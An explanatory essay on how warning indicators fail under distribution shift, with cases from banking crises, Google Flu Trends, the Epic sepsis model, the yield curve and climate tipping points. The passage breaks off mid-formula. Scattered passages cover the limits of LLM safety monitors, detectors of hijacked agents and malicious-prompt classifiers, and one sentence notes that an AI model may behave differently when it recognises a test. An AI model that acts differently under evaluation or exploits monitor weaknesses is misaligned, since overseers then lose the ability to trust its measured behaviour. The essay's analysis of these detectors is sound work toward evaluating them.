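# When Warning Indicators Meet a New Regime: Distribution Shift in Forecasting and in Predicting AI Behaviour

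## What is a warning indicator, and what can change under it?

A warning indicator is a measured quantity with a rule for using it to forecast a later event or state. Central banks watch debt growth for signs of a coming banking crisis. Hospitals compute risk scores from a patient's age and test results, and AI developers run detectors for signs of harmful behaviour in a model. In each case someone tuned the rule on past data, and the forecast depends on new data resembling the old in the respects that matter. Distribution shift is the statistical term for any difference between the data people used to build an indicator and the data they apply it to.

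A regime is a period or set of conditions in which the process that generates the data keeps the same form. Readings can vary widely within one regime. A patient's temperature rises and falls during the day, and a bank has good and bad quarters, without any change in that process. A new strain of virus or a new banking law can change the process. An indicator tuned under the old conditions may then miss events, raise false alarms, or give wrong probabilities.

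### Thresholds, rankings and probabilities

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, publishes early warning indicators (EWIs) for banking crises. One of them is the credit-to-GDP gap, the difference between a country's private debt as a share of GDP and the long-run trend of that share. The indicator gives a warning when it rises above a set value, called the alarm threshold. BIS's *What do EWIs tell us?* (2018) describes how analysts choose the threshold by testing candidates on past data from many countries. A crisis counts as correctly predicted if the indicator crossed the threshold at least once in the 12 quarters before it, and as a missed event if it did not. A crossing with no crisis in the next three years is a false alarm.

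There is a trade-off between missed crises and false alarms. BIS's *Evaluating EWIs* (2018) gives the example of Britain, where the gap stood above 9 before both the 1991 and 2007 crises, but also at some other times. Raising the threshold above 9 reduces false alarms, but at 11.5 it starts to miss the 2007 crisis. Lowering it below 9 only adds false alarms. Among thresholds that catch at least two thirds of crises, the BIS picks the one with the lowest ratio of false alarms to correct warnings, because nobody knows exactly how policymakers weigh the two errors. The evidence behind such a choice is thin. Even for the credit-to-GDP gap, the indicator with the best data, BIS's *Early warning indicators of banking crises* (2018) could draw on only 30 crises.

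What counts as one false alarm also depends on whether the unit is a single output step or a whole sequence. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) studies monitors that score a language model's output step by step. It defines the false alarm risk as the probability that a safe sequence triggers the monitor at any step. A long sequence therefore gives the monitor many chances to raise a false alarm, even if the risk at each step is small.

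Apart from the threshold, an indicator can be good or bad in two separate ways. Discrimination is how well it ranks cases that precede the event above cases that do not. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the share of events caught against the share of other cases wrongly flagged, for every possible threshold. It equals the probability that a random case with the event gets a higher score than a random case without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of all the days with a forecast 30% chance of rain, about 30% should turn out wet. (Confusingly, people also use "calibration" for the setting of a threshold on past data, as the BIS does.)

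An indicator can have one of these virtues without the other. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but even a woman at extreme risk would then appear to need no advanced surgery. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) gives a less artificial example, comparing two models of heart disease risk on data from 2 million British patients. Their AUROCs were almost the same, at 0.771 and 0.776. If treatment started at a 20% risk, the first model, which was well calibrated, would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while the second, which overestimated risk, would select 206.

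### Three kinds of shift

Write x for what the indicator measures and y for the outcome, with y = 1 if the event follows and y = 0 if it does not. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of every pairing of the two. As *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) sets out, it splits into factors in two equivalent ways:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y)

Here P(x) is how often each reading occurs, and P(y) is how often the event occurs, also known as the base rate. P(y | x) is the probability of the event given a reading, which is what a forecaster wants to know. P(x | y) is how often each reading occurs among cases with the event and, separately, among cases without it. Each kind of shift is named for which factor changes and which stays the same. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) found that researchers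 were using one term for opposite things, and proposed definitions to end the confusion.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y | x) does not. The chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do it in cartoons. The pictures look different, but what counts as a cat or a dog stays the same. The change would do no harm if the program had learned P(y | x) perfectly for every possible picture, but real programs only approximate it, and they do so best for the kinds of pictures that were most common in their training examples.

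In label shift, P(y) changes but P(x | y) does not. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a clinic that trains a pneumonia detector in August on chest X-rays, 0.1% of which show the disease. In January the detector flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia looks the same on film as it did in summer, but more people have it. P(y | x) therefore changes too, since a doubtful shadow on the lung is now more likely to be pneumonia.

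Concept shift is a change in the relation between x and y. Americans use different words for soft drinks in different parts of the country, so a translation program can translate the same sentence correctly for one region and incorrectly for another. Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve the term for cases in which one factor stays fixed while the relation changes. They thought cases in which both change were rarer, but so hard that they called them "impossible to solve" for the time being.

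The kind of shift to expect depends partly on what causes what. Diseases cause symptoms, so label shift is the natural first guess when a disease becomes more common. In credit card fraud, according to the same source, the customer's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, so covariate shift is the more natural guess.

### Two cases that the scheme hides

The definition of covariate shift requires P(y | x) to be the same in both regimes, but there are no observations to check this for readings that never occurred in the old regime. The standard correction weights each old example by the new frequency of its reading divided by the old one. If the old frequency was zero, the weight is infinite and there is no example to apply it to. The textbook chapter mentions a face detector that did well on every benchmark but failed on close-ups in which the face filled the image, because the training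 set had none. This fits the definition of covariate shift, but it also requires the detector to extrapolate, and a smooth fit to the old data does not guarantee accurate predictions outside their range.

The other hidden case is a system that responds to being measured. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of a lender that finds that applicants in Oxford shoes repay their loans more often than applicants in sneakers, and starts lending on that basis. Soon all applicants wear Oxfords, without being any more creditworthy. *Performative Prediction* (2020) names and formalizes this kind of forecast. A bank charges a high interest rate to an applicant it considers risky, and the rate itself may affect whether the applicant defaults. A forecast of crime draws police to an area, and the police may deter the crime. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023)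 distinguishes self-fulfilling from self-negating predictions.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) writes the data distribution as D(θ), where θ stands for the settings of the predictor in use, because the distribution depends on those settings. Retraining on fresh data changes θ, which changes the distribution again. For example, when a warning leads people to prevent an event, the warning goes into the record as a false alarm. An AI model may also change its behaviour when it recognises that it is being tested.

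### The same alarm at two base rates

In an example with invented numbers, a clinic screens visitors at the door with a thermometer. Its alarm goes off for 90% of people who have a certain infection and 5% of people who do not. During an outbreak, 20% of visitors are infected. Out of 10,000 visitors, the alarm goes off for 1,800 of the 2,000 who are infected and 400 of the 8,000 who are not, so 1,800 of the 2,200 alarms, or 82%, are correct.

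Some months later only 1% of visitors have the infection. Of 10,000 visitors, 90 of the 100 with the infection set off the alarm, along with 495 of the 9,900 others. An alarm is now right 90 times out of 585, or 15% of the time. The thermometer works exactly as before, but a nurse who still treats an alarm as near-proof will be wrong about five times in six. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general formula. With base rate b, hit rate h and false alarm rate f:

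share of alarms that are right = b·h / (b·h + (1 − b)·f)

When b is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless f is tiny too. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued on this ground that false alarms, more than missed attacks, limit what a system for detecting computer break-ins can do. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same problem in detectors for AI agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector with a respectable AUROC of 0.879 gave 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of cases were attacks. At 0.1%, about one alert in 250 would be right. The BIS warns against a related mistake, which is to treat the share of crises that an indicator signalled as the probability of a crisis after a signal. In the BIS sample,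 the indicator crossed its threshold before 66% of crises, but the probability of a crisis after a crossing was around 50%.

If only the base rate has changed, Bayes' theorem can correct the probability of infection after an alarm. The odds after an alarm are the odds before it multiplied by 0.90/0.05, which is 18. Odds of 1 to 4 become 4.5 to 1, and odds of 1 to 99 become roughly 1 to 5.5, which match the earlier 82% and 15%. Lipton and colleagues prove that under label shift the hit rate and the false alarm rate carry over to the new data, so the clinic can calculate the new base rate from the overall share of alarms. Here 5.85% of visitors set off the alarm, so the base rate is (0.0585 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 1%.

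Pure label shift assumes that the two rates stay the same when the base rate changes, which is often only roughly true. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market*, a guide for makers of medical tests, treats the rates as independent of the base rate provided that the settings and the patients are similar, but often they are not. According to *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, a test developed on hospital patients suspected of having a disease will typically catch a smaller share of cases, and wrongly flag a smaller share of healthy people, when general practitioners use it for screening. Several of the detectors of hijacked agents flagged "hard" harmless cases more often than ordinary ones, so their precision depended on the mix of harmless cases.

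### When the relation itself changes

Now a new strain replaces the old one at the clinic. It seldom causes fever, but a harmless cold that does is also going around. The alarm goes off for 30% of people with the infection and 15% of those without it. The base rate is still 20%, as in the first outbreak. Of 10,000 visitors, 600 with the infection and 1,200 without it set off the alarm, so only a third of alarms are correct, down from 82%.

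The base rate is the same as in the outbreak, so it needs no correction. The clinic does not know this and applies the correction anyway. It sees alarms for 18% of visitors, infers from the old rates that about 15% have the infection, and concludes that an alarm is right 76% of the time.

No single assumed base rate would give the right risk both for visitors who set off the alarm and for those who did not. To get the correct risk of one in three after an alarm with the old factor of 18, the clinic would have to assume that 2.7% of visitors have the infection. It would then put the risk for a visitor who did not set off the alarm at 0.3%, when the true figure is 17%. When an indicator gives a continuous score, correcting the base rate multiplies the odds of every case by the same factor, so it can never change their order. If the new relation between indicator and infection has made the ranking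 wrong, the clinic needs fresh cases with known outcomes, or independent knowledge of how the disease now behaves. *Shift Happens* (2021) likewise describes concept shift in general as hard to adapt to because the relation has changed in an unknown way.

Correcting a model for a new base rate can make its estimates worse, as a case in Van Calster and colleagues' *Calibration* shows. Researchers built a model of coronary artery disease on 5,677 patients at 18 centres, 31% of whom had the disease. Others tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, 44% of whom had it. The higher base rate alone would have made the model's estimates too low, but they were too high and too extreme. Raising the odds to match the new base rate would have increased the overestimates. Re-estimating the model's coefficients on the Innsbruck patients improved the calibration.

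### What held-out data can and cannot show

Developers usually test an indicator on held-out data, which are past cases they set aside before tuning it on the rest. A good result shows that the indicator has done more than memorise its examples. But both sets of cases come from the same regime, so the result estimates performance only in that regime. Medical statisticians call this internal validation and distinguish it from external validation, which uses patients from another place, period or setting. The difference in performance can be large. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers to detect malicious prompts to language models. One reached an AUROC of 0.997 on held-out prompts from its training sources but 0.912 on datasets excluded entirely from training.

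Better held-out tests might close that empirical gap, but there is also a logical gap, which is worse. Suppose every label flips, so that the animals we used to call cats are now called dogs and vice versa, while the pictures stay the same. A classifier that was right 99% of the time on held-out data is now right 1% of the time, and neither the old data nor the new pictures would reveal the change. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that even someone with perfect knowledge of the old P(x, y) and the new P(x) can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in the new regime only if some assumption about the shift determines the new P(y | x).

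Changes milder than a complete reversal cause the same problem. In the thermometer example, suppose alarms fall from 22% of visitors, as in the first outbreak, to 5.85%. If this is label shift, 1% of visitors have the infection and an alarm is right 15% of the time. If it is covariate shift, the chance of infection at a given reading is unchanged, so an alarm is still right 82% of the time, and 7.2% of visitors have the infection. Both explanations fit every reading the clinic has taken. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states the general result that, without outcomes from the new regime, data alone cannot distinguish the two. Tests for shift can detect the fall in alarms, but not which kind of shift caused it. Knowing that infections cause fevers, and not the other way round, favours label shift, though this knowledge comes from medicine and not from the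 thermometer's record.

*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reviews proofs that a learner's success in one regime is not guaranteed to carry over to another, even under covariate shift and even if one classifier does well in both. The inputs of the two regimes must also be close together, in a precise sense. Anyone who relies on an indicator in a new regime is therefore assuming some such link, even if only implicitly, and it is sensible to ask what supports that assumption. For its crisis indicators, the BIS cites evidence that similar variables have had predictive power since at least the 1870s, across many changes in banking. It still warns that structural breaks, such as new regulation, may weaken the indicators, and it regards the long record as only a partial answer to this concern.

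## How have indicators failed in public health, medicine and economics?

Google's flu estimates, a sepsis alarm used in hundreds of American hospitals, and the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates all matched past data well but later became badly inaccurate. The cases differ in what changed and in how long people took to notice.

### Google Flu Trends

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the weekly share of doctor visits that are for influenza-like illness, meaning flu symptoms with or without a laboratory test. The figures come out one to two weeks late. In November 2008 Google launched Google Flu Trends, which used web searches to estimate the same share with a delay of about a day.

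Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, describe the method. They took 50 million of the most common search queries in the United States and tested each one separately for how well its weekly frequency matched the CDC figures in nine regions. They ranked the queries, pooled the best 45, and fitted one equation:

logit(P) = β0 + β1 × logit(Q) + ε

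P is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, Q is the share of searches that use one of the 45 queries, and ε is the error. The logit of a share p is the logarithm of its odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).

The fit used 128 weeks between September 2003 and March 2007. On 42 later, held-out weeks, the average correlation with the CDC figures was 0.97. This was a stricter test than most because the held-out weeks came after the others, but every week in both sets belonged to an ordinary flu season. The CDC had no figures for the summers, so the fit left them out. With so many candidates, some queries matched the flu only because they peak in winter. "High school basketball" was among the top 100, and the fit got much worse when the team added the 81st query, "oscar nominations". Stopping at 45 kept out the obviously irrelevant queries, but some of those 45 may still have followed the season rather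 than the flu.

In the spring of 2009 a new flu strain, H1N1 (swine flu), reached the United States. Google's national estimates of flu-like illness stayed below the normal baseline from May to August. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, added up the weekly excess of flu-like illness over its expected level. The excess for this first wave totalled 10.3 percentage points in the CDC figures and 0.3 in Google's estimates. In New York City, flu-like illness made up 14.3% of emergency visits in the worst week, while Google's estimate peaked at 1.4%. Health officials noticed almost at once that the estimates did not match their local figures.

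Someone who looked only at correlations could have missed the problem. Olson and colleagues found a squared correlation of 0.91 between the national estimates and the CDC figures during this wave, because the two rose and fell together even though the estimates barely moved. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011) found a correlation of only 0.29 in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, using slightly different weeks that excluded two with intense news coverage.

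Cook and colleagues, who worked at Google and the CDC, traced the miss to a change in what people searched for. Searches about complications of flu, such as pneumonia, had made up 42% of the volume of the 45 queries. During the pandemic there were far fewer of these searches than expected from the number of doctor visits, while searches for "symptoms of flu" continued to track the visits closely. People may also search for different things when they fall ill in summer. This was concept shift, in the previous section's terms, because the same amount of illness now produced a different pattern of searches.

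Google refitted the Flu Trends model in September 2009 on data that included the first months of the pandemic. The new version used about 160 queries, mostly about symptoms, and tracked the autumn wave well nationally. Later it made the opposite error and overestimated flu. *Google Disease Trends* (Copeland, Romano and colleagues), Google's own account of the episode, reports an estimate of 10.56% of visits for the week of January 13, 2013, when the CDC figure was 4.52%. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) reports that the estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013.

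Copeland and colleagues blamed heavy news coverage of the flu season, which led healthy but worried people to search for flu. Ginsberg and colleagues had pointed out this risk in 2009. Google had a filter for sudden jumps in searches, but its engineers had built it for news stories that drive searches for three to seven days, and this surge lasted a whole season.

Lazer and colleagues doubt this explanation because they think the coverage is unlikely to have exceeded that of the bird flu scare of 2005–2006 or the 2009 pandemic. The overestimates had also started earlier. In the first week of 2012, Google's estimate was 2.86% and the CDC figure was 1.74%, an overestimate of only about one percentage point but roughly 65% in relative terms. Lazer and colleagues attribute at least part of the problem to changes in Google's search software. In 2011 Google began suggesting related searches to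 users, and in 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms like fever or cough. Either change could increase flu searches even if flu cases did not rise.

Outsiders could not settle the question because Google kept the list of queries secret. Google had reason to do so, since searches for one of the queries rose immediately when the *New York Times* printed it in 2008.

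More recent data would have helped only somewhat. When Copeland and colleagues refitted the same model on data up to 2012, its estimate for the worst week fell from 10.56% to 8.21%, still almost double the true figure. Google switched to a different statistical method in 2013 and gave less weight to searches made during heavy news coverage. Lazer and colleagues counted 23 weeks out of 31 in the next season when the estimates were too high, and the peak was about 30% too high. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015, according to *Social media*, an article on outbreak surveillance.

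### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital chooses. Epic built the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation. The company reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026).

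In a study published in 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital in 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that at an alert threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts for 18% of all patients and still missed two thirds of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients with an alert had sepsis. The alerts also added little to what doctors already knew, since they identified only 183 patients with sepsis (7%) who had not received antibiotics in time.

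Some of the gap comes from a change in what the model was supposed to predict. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Antibiotic orders were also among the model's inputs, so it could do well by picking up signs that a doctor already suspected sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official definitions and discarded scores generated after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis and its timing.

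The mix of patients mattered as well. Patel and colleagues list results from another evaluation, in which the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. It was lowest, at 0.54 and 0.56, in the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and highest in two where fewer than 5% did. The difference in base rate cannot explain this by itself, because the AUROC stays the same under pure label shift, so the patients must have differed in other ways. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses at once.

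COVID-19 then changed hospitals' mix of patients within weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients in hospital fell by 35%, but alerts per day rose by 43%, so the share of patients with an alert went from 9% to 21%. Nurses at Michigan complained, and the hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020. The study did not measure the alerts' accuracy. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and were left with sicker patients.

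In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can refit on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it at four health systems that had refitted it. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original model. But scores were still not on a common scale after refitting, and to catch 60% of cases, one health system needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37. Staff would also have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

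Even the improved AUROC depends on whether predictions are assessed by hospital stay or by hour. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version, without local refitting, at three hospitals near Boston. With one score per hospital stay, the AUROC was 0.86 and there were six false alerts for each true one. When they assessed the predictions hour by hour, as a nurse would see them, the AUROC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for each true one. Epic told the 2026 validation team that 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the old one.

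### The inverted yield curve

The yield on a bond is the annual return to someone who buys it now and holds it until the borrower repays it. Long-term US government bonds usually yield more than short-term ones. When long-term bonds yield less, economists say the yield curve is inverted. This tends to happen when the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has raised short-term rates to reduce inflation and investors expect it to cut them later, often because they expect a weaker economy.

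Arturo Estrella and Frederic Mishkin, in *The Yield Curve as a Predictor of U.S. Recessions* (1996), converted the spread between ten-year and three-month yields into a probability of recession a year later. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York publishes a monthly version, fitted on data from 1959 to 2009. Roughly, it is

probability of recession in 12 months = Φ(−0.53 − 0.63 × spread)

where the spread is in percentage points and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. A spread of +2 gives 4%, a spread of zero gives 30%, and a spread of −1.7 gives 71%.

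The yield curve inverted before all eight US recessions from 1969 to 2020. Its clearest false alarm was in 1966, when growth slowed but no recession followed. This is a very good record, but a short one, and the last success was partly luck, because the curve inverted in 2019 and the 2020 recession began with a pandemic that bond investors had not foreseen.

The curve inverted again in late October 2022 and stayed inverted almost continuously until December 2024. In May 2023 the New York Fed's model put the probability of a recession in May 2024 at 71%. Instead, the US economy grew by nearly 3% in both 2023 and 2024. The last forecasts from this inversion were for December 2025, and no recession had begun by then either. It took years to establish this error, whereas the CDC could expose one in Google's flu estimates within two weeks.

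Some defenders of the indicator said the recession was just late. The recessions of 1990, 2001 and 2007 did begin only after the curve had returned to normal, so a recession could still follow the end of the inversion. But allowing a longer delay makes it easier to count any inversion as a success. A better defence is that a 71% chance of recession leaves a 29% chance of none. The monthly forecasts overlapped and used much the same information, so two years of them amount to little more than a single miss.

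Others think the relation had changed. One explanation concerns the term premium, the extra yield that investors demand for tying up their money for a long time. The Federal Reserve had bought trillions of dollars of bonds since 2008, which pushed long-term yields down and made the curve easier to invert. This probably explains only part of the inversion. Federal Reserve economists Eric Engstrom and Steven Sharpe had proposed an alternative measure in *(Don't Fear) The Yield Curve* (2018) that compares the current three-month rate with the one markets expect in a year and a half. The term premium is small over so short a period, yet this measure also turned negative in late 2022 because investors expected rate cuts.

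This time, investors may have expected rate cuts because they expected inflation to fall from the 9% it had reached in June 2022. The Federal Reserve could then cut rates with or without a recession. High rates also hurt borrowers less than before, because many households and companies had locked in low rates in 2020 and 2021. Campbell Harvey, whose 1986 dissertation first drew attention to the indicator, suggested in January 2023 that the signal might be false, partly because it had become so well known. Companies that see an inversion and put off risky investments may make a severe downturn less likely, so the forecast would partly undermine itself. Eight recessions are too few to show how much each of these factors contributed.

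### The Lucas critique

Robert Lucas gave a general reason to expect such changes in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Economists at the time fitted large models to past data and then used them to calculate what a new policy would do. In simplified form, such a model is

next state = F(current state, policy, θ) + error

where θ stands for the fitted coefficients. Lucas pointed out that these coefficients summarise people's decisions, which depend on what people expect the government to do. If the government follows a rule with settings λ, then the coefficients are really θ(λ). A forecaster who changes the policy in the equation but keeps the old θ is assuming that people will go on behaving as they did under the old rule.

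The standard example is the trade-off between inflation and unemployment. In the 1950s and 1960s, unemployment tended to be lower in years of higher inflation, which suggested that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. But this worked only when people didn't expect the inflation. Once workers and companies came to expect it, they built it into wages and prices. Between 1969 and 1975, US inflation rose from about 5.5% to about 9%, and unemployment rose from about 3.5% to about 8.5%.

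The yield curve is vulnerable to the same problem, since its slope depends on how investors expect the Federal Reserve to respond to inflation and weak growth. The flu estimates match this problem less closely, because Google's engineers changed what people searched for by changing the search suggestions, which doesn't require a change in anyone's expectations.

Lucas's remedy was to model what policy does not alter, such as preferences and the available technology, and to derive people's behaviour from that. Whether anyone has found quantities that stable is debatable. The critique also does not specify how large a change will be. Neil Ericsson and John Irons, in *The Lucas Critique in Practice* (1995), surveyed the papers that cited it and found very little evidence that it had mattered in actual data. The critique is a good reason to distrust a fitted relation after a policy change, but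 it does not by itself show that the relation has failed.

### Shifts in the average level

Michael Clements and David Hendry studied why forecasts fail, most fully in *Forecasting Economic Time Series* (1998) and *Forecasting Non-stationary Economic Time Series* (1999). They listed the possible sources of forecast error, including wrong variables, poor estimates, bad data and changed coefficients, and asked which produce large and persistent errors. They concluded that most serious failures come from shifts in the average level around which a series moves.

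A simple model shows why. Suppose a series returns towards an average μ, closing part of the gap in each period:

y(t) = μ + ρ × (y(t−1) − μ) + ε(t)

Here ρ is between 0 and 1, and ε is a random shock with average zero. If ρ changes while μ stays the same, the forecasts become less accurate, but they are too high about as often as too low, because the series is above μ about as often as below it. If μ rises to a new value μ*, the old model's forecasts are too low by (1 − ρ)(μ* − μ) on average until someone refits it.

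In this example, ρ = 0.5 and the average jumps from 8 to 40. The fitted model forecasts 4 plus half the latest value. After the jump, the true rule is 20 plus half the latest value. Without random shocks, the series runs as follows.

| Period after the shift | Actual value | Fitted model | Its error | Latest value as forecast | Its error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 8 | 16 | 8 | 16 |
| 2 | 32 | 16 | 16 | 24 | 8 |
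| 3 | 36 | 20 | 16 | 32 | 4 |
| 4 | 38 | 22 | 16 | 36 | 2 |
| 5 | 39 | 23 | 16 | 38 | 1 |

Neither method predicts the jump. The fitted model also uses the latest value, but it predicts a fall back towards 8, so it makes the same error every time. The other forecast repeats the latest value, with no assumption about the average, and its error halves in each period. A third method, which economists call intercept correction, adds the fitted model's last error to its next forecast. In period 2 it gives 16 + 16 = 32, which is correct, as are all its later forecasts.

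These methods are less accurate than the fitted model when nothing has shifted. Suppose the average is still 8 and a random shock lifts one reading to 12. The next value will be 10 on average, which is what the fitted model forecasts. Repeating the latest value gives 12. Intercept correction adds the shock of 4 to the model's forecast, as if the shock were lasting, and gives 14. Over many periods, if the shocks have variance σ², the mean squared error is σ² for the fitted model, 2σ²/(1 + ρ) for the latest value, and 2σ² for intercept correction. With ρ = 0.5, the error is a third larger than the model's for the latest value and twice the model's for intercept correction.

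After a shift, the fitted model's mean squared error rises to σ² plus the square of its average miss. Intercept correction is then better if the average miss is larger than σ, the typical size of a shock. Formal tests for breaks are useful partly because a forecaster does not know the size of the miss in advance.

Lazer and colleagues compared Google Flu Trends with other flu forecasts over the 30 weeks after Google revised the model in 2013. Google's estimates were off by 0.211 percentage points on average. A model that used only older CDC figures and the time of year did about as well, at 0.233. Combining Google's estimates with the CDC figures and Google's recent errors reduced the average error to 0.085. This improvement was statistically significant across the regions, but 30 weeks were too few to establish it nationally.

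This works for flu because the CDC supplies the true figure about two weeks later. A forecaster who uses the yield curve has to wait at least a year to learn the error, and has few recessions from which to estimate a correction because they occur several years apart.

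## Do early warnings of climate tipping points hold for every kind of tipping?

No ocean current or large ice sheet has collapsed since people began taking measurements, whereas forecasters who rely on the yield curve have eight recessions to learn from. Lohmann points out in *Predicting tipping points* (2026) that nobody can check a method of forecasting these collapses on earlier cases, so the theory behind it has to be very strong.

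A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a system moves, often abruptly, to a different state. Some systems recover more and more slowly from small disturbances as they approach such a threshold, a pattern called critical slowing down. It follows from general mathematics, so it should appear in lakes, forests and ocean currents alike, even if nobody can model them well. But the mathematics covers only one of the ways a system can tip.

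### How a flattening valley becomes a warning

Imagine a ball in a valley, with a ridge on one side and a deeper valley beyond the ridge. The ball's position stands for the state of the system, such as the strength of a current. The slopes stand for the processes that bring the system back to its usual state, and the weather keeps giving the ball small random pushes. If a push moves the ball a distance x from the valley floor, it rolls back at a speed proportional to x:

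dx/dt = −λx

Here λ is the recovery rate, which is higher in a steep valley than in a shallow one. After a time Δt, a fraction exp(−λΔt) of the displacement remains. Suppose a warming climate makes the valley shallower and the ridge lower. The ball then takes longer to return after each push. At the threshold, the valley floor and the ridge merge, λ reaches zero, and the ball rolls into the other valley.

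Nobody can push an ocean current and time its return, but a record of its natural ups and downs contains the same information. With readings at intervals of Δt, the model becomes

x(t+1) = φ·x(t) + noise, where φ = exp(−λΔt)

The number φ is the autocorrelation, the correlation between each reading and the one before. As λ falls to zero, φ rises to 1 and the variance rises too. If the noise has variance σ² and the series has variance V, then V = φ²V + σ², because the noise is independent of the previous reading. Solving gives V = σ²/(1 − φ²). With yearly readings, the values are as follows.

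| Autocorrelation φ | Recovery rate λ per year | Years to recover halfway | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1 | 1.33σ² |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 6.6 | 5.3σ² |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 69 | 50σ² |

Most of the rise in variance comes late. Each reading in a slow series also largely repeats the last, so it takes a long record to establish that φ has changed. Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014), in *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, found that the signals gave up to 250 years' warning of a collapse in a climate model, but only after about 550 years of monitoring.

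Predicting the date of the collapse requires a further assumption about how λ approaches zero. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026) gives the rules for two common types of threshold. In a fold, the type described above, the square of λ falls in a straight line if conditions change steadily. In a Hopf bifurcation, where small oscillations start to grow instead of dying out, λ itself falls in a straight line.

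The difference greatly changes the estimated tipping date. Suppose λ has fallen from 1.0 to 0.8 in 50 years. For a fold, λ² has fallen from 1 to 0.64, and at that pace it will reach zero in another 89 years. For a Hopf bifurcation, λ itself falls at a steady pace and will reach zero in another 200 years. Most studies of climate tipping assume a fold, but Lohmann notes that several simple models of the Atlantic circulation tip through a Hopf bifurcation.

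### Three kinds of tipping

The valley that slowly flattens until it disappears is an example of bifurcation-induced tipping. Slowing down must occur here because the threshold is defined as the point where λ reaches zero.

In noise-induced tipping, an unusually strong push sends the ball over the ridge while the valley keeps its shape. A severe drought might do this to a rainforest. The recovery rate does not change beforehand, so neither φ nor the variance shows a trend. The report Global Tipping Points (2023) describes this kind of tipping as generally unpredictable.

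The two kinds often occur together, because a lower ridge is easier to cross. In the standard fold model, the height of the ridge above the valley floor is proportional to the 3/2 power of the distance from the threshold. Halving the distance reduces the height to about 35% of its earlier value, and the expected wait for a chance crossing grows exponentially with the height. Slowing down can therefore indicate a growing risk of a chance collapse, but the collapse may come well before the system reaches the threshold.

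Rate-induced tipping happens when conditions change too fast for the system to keep up. A simple example is

dx/dt = (x + p)² − 1

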